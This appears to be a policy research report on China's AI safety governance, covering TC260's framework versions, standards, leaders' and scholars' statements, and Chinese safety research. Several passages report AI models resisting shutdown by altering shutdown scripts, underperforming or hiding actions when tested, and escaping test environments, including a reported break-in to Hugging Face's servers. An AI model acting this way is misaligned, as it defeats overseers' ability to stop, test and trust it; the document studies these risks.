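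The drafters also expanded the passages on misuse. Version 1.0 already covered the danger that AI could help people obtain knowledge about nuclear or biochemical weapons. Version 2.0 added missiles and the concern that terrorists could use models that look up documents while composing an answer. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern AI training inevitably takes in knowledge with both peaceful and military uses. The official English text confusingly calls the problem "loss of control over knowledge", which here means that information reaches the wrong people, not that an AI escapes its operators.

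TC260 published version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. It prepared this version under the CAC's guidance with research institutes, companies and the CAC's data and technology centre, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The table compares the three versions.

| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | None on loss of control | Adds "trusted application, preventing loss of control" | Keeps it, and adds that AI must always stay under human control |
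| Loss of control | A future possibility | A future possibility, after a sudden leap in intelligence | Also covers behaviour that models have already shown |
| Misuse it emphasises | Nuclear and biochemical weapons | The same, plus missiles and terrorists' access | Automated cyberattacks, under a heading of their own |
| Countermeasures | General | Emergency shutdown controls; no weapons data in training | Adds continual testing and regulatory "sandboxes" |
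| Open-weight models | No detailed treatment | Flaws spread to later models; criminals can train malicious ones | People can remove safeguards; nobody can repair every copy |
| Guidance to developers | General advice | Part of more than 30 measures, from research to use | Same four stages, from research to use |

Sources disagree about how version 1.0 classified risks. Geopolitechs sorts them into the framework's current three classes. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that version 2.0 added the third class, derivative risks. Version 1.0 already mentioned some of these risks, including AI's effects on employment, so the disagreement is mostly about which heading they came under.

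### The three classes of risk in version 3.0

*Inherent* risks come from the technology itself, including models, algorithms, training data and the chips and software they run on. A chatbot inventing an answer is one example. *Application* risks come from how people use AI, whether they make mistakes or deliberately do harm, as when a criminal uses an AI agent to break into a company's network. *Derivative* risks are AI's wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, including the possibility that AI escapes human control.

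This list includes both catastrophic risks and much more ordinary ones, such as badly labelled training data. One of the inherent risks is that "certain countries" will use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. A safety researcher abroad would probably not expect to find this in the same chapter as models that deceive people, but the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security".

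Loss of control appears in all three of TC260's risk classes. The inherent risks include models that break rules to complete a task, take system permissions or outside resources without authorisation, and bypass security measures. The application risks include agents that launch a cyberattack nobody asked for while pursuing a legitimate goal. The derivative risks include the more general danger of humans losing control of AI.

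A box in the text gives examples that TC260 attributes to industry reports. Some models did not stop when users ordered a shutdown, and changed or disabled the shutdown script. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Some broke out of their test environment to improve their scores and got into real systems. The box shows that a committee working under China's internet regulator takes these reports seriously, but it names no models or developers, so it adds no new evidence that the incidents happened.

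TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes it harder to control models, to interrupt them and to trust the results of safety tests. Unreliable results are a particular problem for China because its main check before launch is a test. The current test mostly covers content, and a model is unlikely to hide banned political opinions during it. But if officials later tested for dangerous abilities, a model that hid them could pass.

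The preface goes further and describes AI as already showing signs of accelerating its own progress, with models optimising themselves and each improvement helping to produce the next. TC260 wants people to watch whether the speed and direction of this process will go beyond what humans can foresee and control. Version 1.0 had described AI's growing independence as something that might happen one day.

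### Open-weight models

Sheehan and Singer judge that Version 2.0 contained the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. A flaw in such a model can spread to everything other developers build on it. The only remedy Version 2.0 proposed was to "strengthen" the assessment of how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

Version 3.0 describes the problem more precisely. Users can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and no developer can fix every copy. TC260 also criticises closed models, because a single company designs their safeguards, outsiders can hardly audit them and users can't adjust them. Criticising both kinds of model suits China, whose companies publish many leading open-weight models.

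The new version also specifies prohibited conduct for people who download and use open-source models, according to a television interview with Wen reposted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). But the document is voluntary, so it can't ban anything, and it would hardly deter someone who wanted to strip the safeguards from a model.

### Grading and agents

TC260 grades risks by what people use an AI system for, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it. Riskier systems are supposed to get stricter safeguards. The method first appeared in version 2.0, and the first appendix to version 3.0 sets out its principles.

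A draft national standard turns this into five levels, from "low" to "extraordinarily major". An appendix lists risks in five domains: computer systems, information, the physical world, people's thinking (together with derivative risks), and ethics. According to China Briefing, the highest and strictest applicable standard decides the overall level. A system rated "low" in four domains and "major" in the fifth would presumably count as "major". This suits rare disasters better than the 90% pass mark for chatbots' answers, because good results elsewhere can't offset one very bad one.

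Even so, the method suits finished products better than unreleased models, because two of the three factors concern how people use a system. A very capable model that only a few engineers can access would score high on intelligence but could score low on scale, and it might not have a defined use yet.

The second appendix to version 3.0 is a framework for managing the risks of AI agents, systems that plan a task and carry it out with software tools. It is about three times as long as the appendix on grading. The main text groups agents' risks under four headings, which are easy to see in an agent that books business trips:

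- Identity and permissions: the agent has access to the whole company's email when it only needs a calendar.
- Reasoning and planning: it misunderstands "the cheapest option" and cancels the meeting.
- Tools: an attacker has tampered with the booking service it calls.
- Memory: someone has planted a false bank account in its stored notes, or it leaks an employee's passport number.

None of these is catastrophic in itself. An agent that cancels the wrong meeting is out of control only in the way a faulty machine is, and its owner can switch it off. But the principle on preventing loss of control connects everyday failures with extreme ones, since it begins with agents' behaviour and ends with keeping AI under human control. Work on everyday failures could help with both, because limits on permissions, activity logs and a reliable off switch are useful in either case, though less so against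 a model that was actively trying to defeat them.

### The call for shared principles

The statement of principles in version 3.0 calls for active research into consensus principles for dealing with AI's catastrophic risks. Elsewhere, TC260 supports international cooperation and a broadly agreed global governance framework.

The call is only a phrase in a long sentence that also makes promoting AI innovation "the first priority". It does not define a catastrophic risk, propose a level of ability at which developers should stop, or name anyone to do the research. Chinese researchers and diplomats could still find it useful, because they can now cite a document written under the CAC's guidance when they want to discuss the subject with foreigners.

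### From framework to standard to rule

A framework can gain force in stages. TC260 lists the risks, plans standards to address them, and then drafts those standards. Officials then use the standards when they review companies, or a ministry refers to them in a rule. Although version 3.0 isn't mandatory, Wen calls it a "ruler" that regulators can use to measure companies.

TC260 moved fairly quickly after version 1.0, publishing a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out four months later, in January 2025. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) noted that technical standards plans from those months included frontier risks. Some standards on labelling AI content were in force by autumn 2025. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard on grading, but by April 2026 it had not updated the overall plan to match the new version.

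By then TC260 had moved this work to WG9, a working group on AI safety that it set up on 20 March 2026. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and its vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency centre (CNCERT), a police research institute and a centre that evaluates IT security. AI Safety in China reports that at the first meeting Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for exploring how countries could recognise each other's test results.

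TC260's list of priorities for 2026 was more down to earth:

- the grading of AI applications
- companies' maturity in AI security
- human-like interactive services
- agents
- safety guardrails
- data security and personal information

Agents and guardrails could both bear on catastrophic risks, but no item mentions biological weapons or models that deceive their testers. In May the group discussed 16 proposed national standards with more than 350 representatives of over 200 organisations, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). Sina's *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (2026) reported that by July the group was preparing to release AI safety standards for six fields of use for public comment. Sector standards make sense for a hospital or a school, but they aren't designed to test whether a general-purpose model can help someone make a pathogen.

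Other documents cover accidents and misbehaving agents. On 22 September 2025, a week after version 2.0, TC260 issued an emergency response guide, but it does not explicitly cover frontier risks, according to AI Safety in China. In spring 2026 the AI agent OpenClaw spread rapidly through China. Several agencies published warnings about it, and TC260 drafted a practice guide on how to install, configure, use and uninstall it safely.

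In May the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on agents in general. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the security risks.

The document most likely to bind companies is a mandatory national standard on agents. The Standardization Administration approved the project in July 2026, and a report carried by Xinhua describes it as the first mandatory standard of its kind in the world. China Mobile, an electronics standards institute and CNCERT lead the drafting, under the CAC. The standard is meant to turn general red lines into requirements that testers can check, and to give regulators a legal basis for inspections and decisions on which products may enter the market. It responds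 to risks such as agents exceeding their permissions, misusing tools or departing from what the user intended. The standard is therefore close to a binding rule on the milder forms of loss of control, but it will apply only to agents offered to the public.

Regulating these risks also requires the ability to test for them. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reports that when version 3.0 came out, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said China still lacked routine professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. These tests are more basic than tests for deception. In February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, but the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list.

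### Models with no public users

The largest gap is that the rules do not cover models a company uses only internally. The coming standard on agents will not close this gap because, like the Interim Measures, it applies only to services for the public. Version 3.0 has a section of guidance for model researchers and developers, which covers an earlier stage than the binding rules do, but developers do not have to follow it.

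This gap matters more for catastrophic risks than for content. Banned content can't affect public opinion until a model is released, so a censor can reasonably wait until then. But some of the break-outs that TC260 describes happened during tests, when a model may have no public users. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got round the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. If an unreleased model did the same in a laboratory in Beijing, the Interim Measures would not require the company to tell anyone. Self-improvement would also happen mainly inside companies, where developers use existing models to help build new ones.

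The law still partly covers internal models. They may need an ethics review, but its value depends on how seriously the committee takes "controllability". If a model broke into someone else's network, cybersecurity and criminal laws could apply, but only after the damage was done.

The CASS scholars' planned version 4.0 of their model AI law would do more to close the gap. Its outline would require developers of foundation models to monitor and assess risks throughout a model's life, and to take technical measures against catastrophes that could result from loss of control or a chain of failures. These duties would apply even to developers without a public product. Like the earlier versions, version 4.0 is only a proposal.

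Open-weight models leave a second gap, because a developer can publish one without running a service. The legal scholars Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe point out that China lacks adequate ways to assess these models' risks or track where they spread. They don't think such models urgently need regulation yet, but they expect this could change quickly if the models' abilities jump. They propose creating a permanent assessment centre and sorting models by how capable they are and how far they could spread.

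### Forecast or signal?

Sheehan and Singer see the framework mainly as a plan for future Chinese rules. They compare it with the voluntary AI risk framework from America's standards institute, and expect China to turn its own into binding standards much faster. As further evidence, they point out that TC260 released version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event, although the UN General Assembly meeting the following week would have been a better venue for diplomacy.

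The framework also seems to be meant for foreign readers. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) came with an English text, and its stated purpose was to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic programme. An expert quoted by China Daily praised version 2.0 for showing China's openness and offering a "China solution". Version 3.0 appeared shortly before talks with the United States in which AI was expected to be a major topic. The concern may still be sincere, since a government can want other countries to notice something it also believes.

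A better test is which parts of the framework have become standards. Sheehan and Singer give labelling as an example, but the 2022 deep synthesis rule already required providers to label synthetic content, so labelling standards were likely anyway. Agents are also a doubtful example, because the guidelines on agents and the approval of the mandatory standard both came before version 3.0, which in this case followed policy more than it predicted it. Grading is the best evidence that the framework forecasts standards, because it was new in version 2.0 and a draft standard followed.

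The framework has been a much weaker guide to rules on weapons and extreme loss of control. It has listed these dangers since 2024, but the state's main standard on generative AI, issued since then, does not cover them. So the framework seems to be a fairly good guide to future rules on products that people can buy or use. On catastrophic risks, it has so far been better evidence of what Chinese experts and officials worry about than of what they will require of companies.

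That could change quickly if officials added a test for dangerous abilities to the existing filing. A mandatory standard requiring such a test would be strong evidence for the forecast view. Extending the test to unreleased models would be harder, because ministries may need a stronger legal basis than they now have.

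## What do Chinese leaders and scholars say about the dangers of AI?

In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must keep refining measures "to forestall loss of control" of AI. In September China's foreign ministry dismissed an American executive's warnings about advanced AI as "fearmongering". In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that AI could threaten human survival. All three statements have some official backing, but they are not obviously consistent.

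### How to weigh a Chinese statement

The weight of a Chinese statement about AI's dangers depends most on the speaker's rank. When Xi or the Party's Central Committee takes a position, every ministry has to work with it, whereas a professor's opinion doesn't bind anyone. Professors still matter more than they would in Washington. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, points out that they fill the government's advisory bodies, while Chinese executives are less eager and less able to shape public debates on policy.

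It is harder to judge whether speakers mean what they say. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter essay, explains that experts generally avoid contradicting the Party, and that some repeat a message because officials told them to. But experts have considerable freedom where the leaders have not settled on a view, so their choice of topics is some evidence of what they believe. Some may discuss AI safety mainly to look like far-sighted members of a global elite, which is more likely if they took up the subject recently and have little to say about it.

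The scientists in Logogram's essay made most of their remarks in Chinese, often to entirely Chinese audiences and without any publicity in English. This also suggests that they weren't trying to deceive foreigners, whereas a diplomat at the United Nations has obvious reasons to sound responsible.

Finally, one can check whether money, staff or rules follow.

### Xi and the Party leadership

For years Party leaders said that AI should be *anquan* (which can mean "safe" or "secure"), reliable and controllable. Sheehan thinks they mostly meant national security and China's own control of the technology. The more specific idea that AI should always be under human control came from a lower level of government. The science ministry's expert committee wrote this in 2021, and Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative used nearly the same words in October 2023.

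The leadership went further in July 2024 at the Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy about every five years. Its decision called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Because *anquan* is ambiguous, Sheehan looked at the clause's context. It appears in a passage on public safety, after food, drugs and biosecurity, and the decision deals with AI-generated content in a separate section. Sheehan concludes that the leaders were thinking of large-scale threats to the public, not censorship.

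It is less clear which threats they had in mind. An official explainer listed AI's effects on jobs, privacy and international relations. A later article in the *People's Daily* called for "frontier safety technology" and controllable large models, which is closer to what foreign safety researchers worry about.

In August 2024, Sheehan argued that Chinese views were changing quickly, with the plenum as important evidence. Leading scientists began to raise the dangers of AI around 2020, more did so after ChatGPT appeared, and their concerns then began to show up in official documents. Sheehan did not claim that safety had become the top priority. The leaders were at least as worried about falling further behind the United States, and advisers still quoted the Party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security.

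The Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so top leaders, also holds study sessions led by experts. When Sheehan wrote, Gao Wen of Peking University was the only scientist who had led one on AI. In 2021 Gao co-wrote a paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can. It argues that such a system could improve itself until it far surpassed people, and that without enough countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". But Gao led the session in 2018, three years before the paper, so it is not evidence that the Politburo heard this argument.

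Xi's speech of 17 July 2026 is much better evidence. Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. According to The Straits Times, he also told the authorities to watch the "intrinsic" and "derivative" risks of AI. These closely match two of the three classes in TC260's framework. Safety was the second of the speech's four main points, after openness and innovation. Xi repeated the line about human control on a visit to Washington in September (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*).

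Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries over AI would lead to a "gray rhino", a huge and obvious danger that people ignore. In 2023 Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the UN, compared AI to a runaway horse and wanted humanity to be able "to press the stop button at critical moments".

Both quotations appear in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo with about a dozen such entries. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). It chose statements that show China's willingness to coordinate, so the memo leaves out evidence to the contrary. Nearly all the statements come from international settings, such as Davos, the UN or a summit with an American president, which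 makes the memo a good guide to what Chinese officials will tell foreigners but a weaker guide to what they tell each other.

### What the security minister fears

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, runs China's main intelligence agency. The Straits Times reports that his essay of 13 September 2026 named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber among the American models that could endanger the computer systems behind China's essential services. Chen also described AI as an immediate risk to the Party's hold on power, according to The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact* (2026). Foreign hackers or Chinese citizens could cause both dangers with AI that works as they intend, so neither danger requires an AI to escape anyone's control.

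Several observers think Beijing worries most about AI's threat to social order and Party control. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a column in The Straits Times, argues that Beijing's more immediate fear is people using AI to tear society apart. Puel, in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026), describes China's AI race as inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control. Sheehan, in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, finds that fear of job losses has also risen sharply over two years and seems to have reached senior officials, who are worried about the public's anxiety as well.

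The government has also begun to link AI to particular weapons. In November 2025 the State Council's information office published a white paper on arms control that described the risks of combining AI with dual-use chemicals, which have both civilian and military uses, as "increasingly prominent". According to AI Safety in China, this appears to be the first central government policy document to do so explicitly. The white paper's passages on nuclear, biological and cyber threats do not mention dangers from AI. The drafters may have singled out chemicals because China had just co-hosted an international workshop on that subject.

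### The essay in *Qiushi*

In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay in the official outlet *Qiushi* on the challenges of governing AI globally, Qing Yuan (2026) warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing writes that during an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and might even threaten human survival. The phrase usually means a rapid cycle of AI improving itself, though some Chinese readers take it more loosely. Sheehan calls Qing's warning the strongest language on existential risk so far in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs (2026), in the blog post *Trump on superintelligence*.

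The warning is one sentence in a long essay. It ends a paragraph on cross-border risks, after faked recordings of politicians, AI attacks on cities' water and power systems, and military AI that could escalate a conflict by mistake. Qing introduces it as even more alarming than these, but much of the essay is about grievances such as rich countries' dominance of AI, export controls and exclusive clubs that bypass the UN.

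Qing's remedies are also much milder than the warning. They include better monitoring, shared safety tools and emergency response, but not slowing AI development. Because rival countries will not agree on everything soon, Qing suggests they start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Cooperation on these might build trust, but it would not directly help to deal with a model that had escaped control.

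It is unclear whether the essay represents the leadership's view. jacquesthibs notes that some may read it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy. But the journal published it deliberately. Its website ran the section on risks again eleven days later, in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), and kept the sentence about human survival.

The website had also discussed the subject at length in July, when Zhong Yan (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？*, described how two OpenAI models had broken out of a cybersecurity test that month. The models reached the internet, worked out that the model-sharing site Hugging Face might hold material for the test, and got into its servers. Zhong explained how a machine could do great harm without malice, using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an imaginary AI that turns the whole Earth into paper clips because its only goal is to make them. Zhong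 also gave both sides of the scientific argument. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of AI escaping control completely at 10% to 20%, while Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks people who fear a takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines.

Zhong concluded that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk, then blamed the accident on America's market-led approach to AI. Zhong may both believe in the danger and be using it to criticize the United States.

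### Scientists who worry, and their doubters

Some of China's best-known scientists have been more direct than its officials. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University won the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science. In 2023 he co-wrote a paper with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They warned that unchecked AI could end in human extinction, and wanted large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Another co-author was Xue Lan, who chairs the committee behind the science ministry's ethical norms. In 2025 Yao said that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people".

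Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI posed a risk of extinction in both the short and the long term. That year Zeng also signed an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. In April 2026, on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders, Zeng said that nobody had a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe.

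In November 2025 Zeng co-led a report for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. About 40 Chinese and foreign experts contributed. They described risks to "even human survival" and proposed international emergency procedures, such as suspending dangerous experiments. But according to AI Safety in China, the official accounts of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and left out AI safety.

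Zhou Bowen of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory argues that safety should advance as fast as capability. Zhou calls this the "AI-45° Law", because a graph of one against the other would be a 45-degree line.

The views of Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, are less clear. In 2015 he hoped that a "super brain" would be less narrow-minded than humanity. He later co-wrote the 2021 paper with Gao and signed the same open letter as Zeng. In mid-2025 he said the right response to a sharp spear was to build a stronger shield, not to blunt the spear. Logogram's essay criticizes the 2021 paper, which recommends evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give AI human values and in the next paragraph calls this extremely difficult. The essay also notes that Huang's academy has not produced much safety research.

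Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research at Tsinghua, said in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. Zhang is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, and so has a commercial reason to stress the problem.

Many of their colleagues are less worried, mostly because they don't expect very powerful AI soon. In 2024, Gao himself described AGI as a distant possibility. According to The Wire China, most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and saw current methods as promising but probably inadequate. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) describes a growing group of sceptics who think the technology is overhyped and may not bring the growth that people expect. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) found high levels of optimism among policymakers and the public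 in March 2026.

Fu and the *Times* wrote before the Hugging Face break-in, and opinions may have changed since. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, now wants its next model to be "fully self-training". In November jacquesthibs had the impression that Chinese AI companies believed in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. People with those views would expect AI to disrupt the economy but not to overpower anyone.

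### Why CAICT ranked loss of control so low

CAICT published a 58-page report on AI safety in November 2025. Its four authors had ties to an industry alliance, CAICT itself, and the ministries for industry and public security, according to ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. The report is therefore a better guide to how officials set priorities than a professor's speech would be. It lists loss of control over AI as a risk but ranks it as a medium-to-low priority.

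| Priority | Severity | Likelihood | Maturity of the technology | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | Risk already appears in current systems | None given |
| Medium | Relatively low | High | High | Chatbots in some industries leak data |
| Medium to low | Very high | Low in the near term | Low | AGI becomes self-aware or escapes control |
| Low | Limited | Not specified | Early | Uses of AI still at the proof-of-concept stage |

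This method is reasonable for deciding what inspectors should do this year, but it isn't a good way to prepare for a disaster. A technology that doesn't exist yet can't do much harm soon, so considering both likelihood and maturity counts the same fact twice against a distant catastrophe. The method also ignores how long the preparations would take. CAICT partly makes up for this by calling for long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

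Later events have undercut CAICT's estimate of how likely loss of control is. CAICT linked loss of control to AGI, but the models that got into Hugging Face eight months later were not AGI.

CAICT's testing followed similar priorities. It tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) and found that people without expertise could get working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. It rated two models high-risk. Its safety benchmark covered models' "appeal for power" when it began in April 2024. By early 2025, CAICT was reporting benchmark results only for false answers, though it has since widened the benchmark again.

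Zhou Hui leads the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences group working on a model AI law. In an academic essay that AI Safety in China summarises, Zhou argued that superintelligence could threaten human survival, and that the State Council should therefore have legal power to suspend the development or use of particular high-risk systems. The council could use this "safety valve" only under strict conditions.

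### The reaction to calls for a slowdown

In June and July 2026, American AI executives and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies said that safety might require slower development. The Chinese press reported this, but officials did not respond. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay proposing to "pace the frontier". He also wrote that America could slow down only as much as its lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China, allowed, and called for tighter chip export controls to protect that lead. The foreign ministry's "fearmongering" remark was a response to this essay, which the *Global Times*, a nationalist state newspaper, called a "Cold War script".

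Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, disagree with people who took this as a rejection of all cooperation on safety. State media mostly attacked what Amodei had said about China and said little about pacing. Sheehan and Zhuang consider this predictable, because the Party will always answer an attack on itself before it discusses a technical proposal. They found scepticism in the wider technology and policy community about Amodei's motives and about whether a slowdown was feasible. Some influential advisers told Sheehan and Zhuang that they were increasingly concerned about frontier risks and interested in pacing as one response.

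Nobody else can check those conversations. Sheehan and Zhuang also stress that the community is "in no way embracing pacing". But some public evidence supports their distinction between scepticism and rejection. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) analyses 61 Chinese articles and posts about four Western essays on advanced AI, including an earlier one by Amodei. The writers took no position in 85% of them, and only 43% mentioned the rivalry with America, which was central to all four essays. One financial news site translated almost all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that described the Party as a threat. The study found no coherent state narrative. However, a neutral summary does not show that its writer, or anyone else, was persuaded.

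State media have not entirely rejected the idea that AI's dangers are shared. In the *Global Times* article *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Chen Qingrui (2026) argued that winning the race would not protect the winner from AI's risks. But two days later the newspaper published Qi's (2026) *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, which quoted experts who thought both sides of the American debate over slowing AI down wanted to contain China.

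China also has practical reasons not to slow AI development. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026) reports that in March the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one, and points out that countries closing a gap rarely agree to stop. Irene Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026) translates a widely read post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, who wrote that refusing to work on AI would achieve nothing because other companies would develop it anyway. Liu especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and thought everyone should have cheap and open access to it.

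### Political control and diplomacy

The China Media Project, a research group, argued in 2025 that Sheehan and others were too quick to see Chinese and international views of AI safety converging. Its main evidence is China's national standard for generative AI, which lists violations of the core socialist values first among the risks. Ten of the 17 companies that had signed a voluntary pledge on AI safety helped write that standard. A set of sample test questions sold as a supplement to the standard treated advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and public art as a possible form of terrorism.

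The group's researcher, Alex Colville, also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Those from Zhipu and DeepSeek recommended none and described the government's work to preserve ethnic cultures. Alibaba's recommended some but also praised official initiatives. The test was tiny, but the larger studies of censorship in Chinese models are consistent with it. Colville adds that safety researchers consider AI that helps authoritarian governments shape public opinion a catastrophic risk, so enforcing this kind of "safety" could make that risk worse.

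The China Media Project is largely right about what the state enforces. Even CAICT acknowledges that Chinese evaluations focus on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones pay more attention to frontier risks. The argument is weaker as an account of what every Chinese leader or scholar means by the dangers of AI. The Third Plenum dealt with online content in a different section, and warnings about human survival cannot plausibly refer to a chatbot's opinions on Taiwan.

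Another explanation is that talk of safety serves China's diplomacy. A piece from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, makes this argument about every major power. In its account, American talk of existential risk presents American companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it, and Europe's emphasis on ethics extends its expertise in regulation. China's description of AI safety as a "global public good" challenges Western dominance and supports its case for giving more countries a say. The timing of some statements fits this explanation, since Xi gave the July speech at a high-level international meeting in the month that China launched its own organisation for cooperation on AI.

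Chinese leaders' concern about AI may not last, even if it is sincere. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that Chinese policy has swung between control and growth since 2017, depending on how the leaders saw the country's technology and economy. By 2026 China had nearly caught up in AI, which should make it easier for its leaders to be cautious. A weak economy or a new American lead could make it harder.

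### Evidence that would separate concern from positioning

Warnings to a domestic audience are the easiest evidence to find. The plenum decision, the *Qiushi* essay and years of Chinese-language speeches make it very unlikely that the whole discussion is a show for foreigners. They are much weaker evidence of how the leaders rank the risk of catastrophe against growth, unemployment or political stability.

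Chen Yixin and Zhong Yan both wrote about American models, and TC260 does not name the developers in its examples of models resisting shutdown. It would be more telling if officials admitted that Chinese models were dangerous. CAICT, a state think tank, came closest when it publicly rated Chinese companies' products as high-risk in its coding tests, but those tests concerned misuse, not loss of control.

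Sheehan suggested two signs to watch for in 2024: stronger institutions for frontier safety, ideally a national one like Britain's, and rules requiring developers to test for dangerous abilities. The first has partly appeared in the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutions that represents China among national AI safety institutes and whose leaders include Yao, Zeng and Xue. The tests for a filing still mostly cover content, so the second has not appeared. Neither the plenum's clause nor Qing Yuan's essay specifies a budget or an agency to do the work.

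The most convincing evidence that Chinese leaders take these dangers seriously would be a decision that put China at a disadvantage, such as holding back a leading Chinese model because it could help people make weapons or because it evaded its developer's controls. No such case is known so far. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) could probably hold back a model by withholding its filing number, though outsiders might never find out.

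## Do the rules leave room for safety research in China?

Chinese researchers published 57 papers on the safety of frontier AI in April 2026, and the Interim Measures exempt most of this kind of research. Researchers face tighter limits from funding, computing power, political caution and the kind of safety work that companies will pay for.

### How many papers, and who writes them

The figures come from Concordia AI, which published its first report on the subject in October 2023. The forum post *New report on the state of AI safety in China* (2023) reproduces that report's summary. Concordia AI's second report, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), explains the method. Staff collect papers and preprints to which Chinese authors contributed substantially, and keep only those about large models or AI models for science. This excludes many safety papers on smaller models, including much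 of the work on interpretability (explaining what happens inside a model).

| Period | Papers per month | Key research groups |
|---|---|---|
| April to about October 2023 | 6 on average | 13 |
| The six months to spring 2024 | Nearly 15 on average | 11 |
| June 2025 | About 36 | Not available |
| April 2026 | 57 | 28 |

EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) takes the figures for 2025 and 2026 from Concordia's July 2026 report. Each figure covers a single month, which may be unusual. But Concordia's database held over 700 papers for April 2023 to November 2025, about 22 a month, which is consistent with a steady rise.

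The number of groups Concordia counts depends heavily on its threshold. In 2024 it counted a group if one of the group's researchers was among the last two or three authors, usually the senior ones, on at least three papers. The list got shorter that year because Concordia had raised its standard, even though output had more than doubled. Of the 28 groups in 2026, 20 were at universities. Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored roughly one paper in ten.

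Concordia also defines safety broadly. Its count includes work on watermarking and deepfake detection, which helps companies comply with the labelling rule, as well as tests for power-seeking in models. The rise from 6 papers to 57 therefore doesn't show how much research on loss of control has grown. It also doesn't show whether China's share of the world's safety research has grown, since other countries are publishing more too.

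### What the papers are about

In 2024 the most common subject was alignment, which means making a model's behaviour match what people want. Groups at Fudan University and ByteDance studied "unlearning", which removes particular knowledge from a trained model. Tianjin University researchers built a test for power-seeking and for cooperation with other AI systems. In 2025 AI Safety in China reported papers on deception and on the risk that agents will copy themselves.

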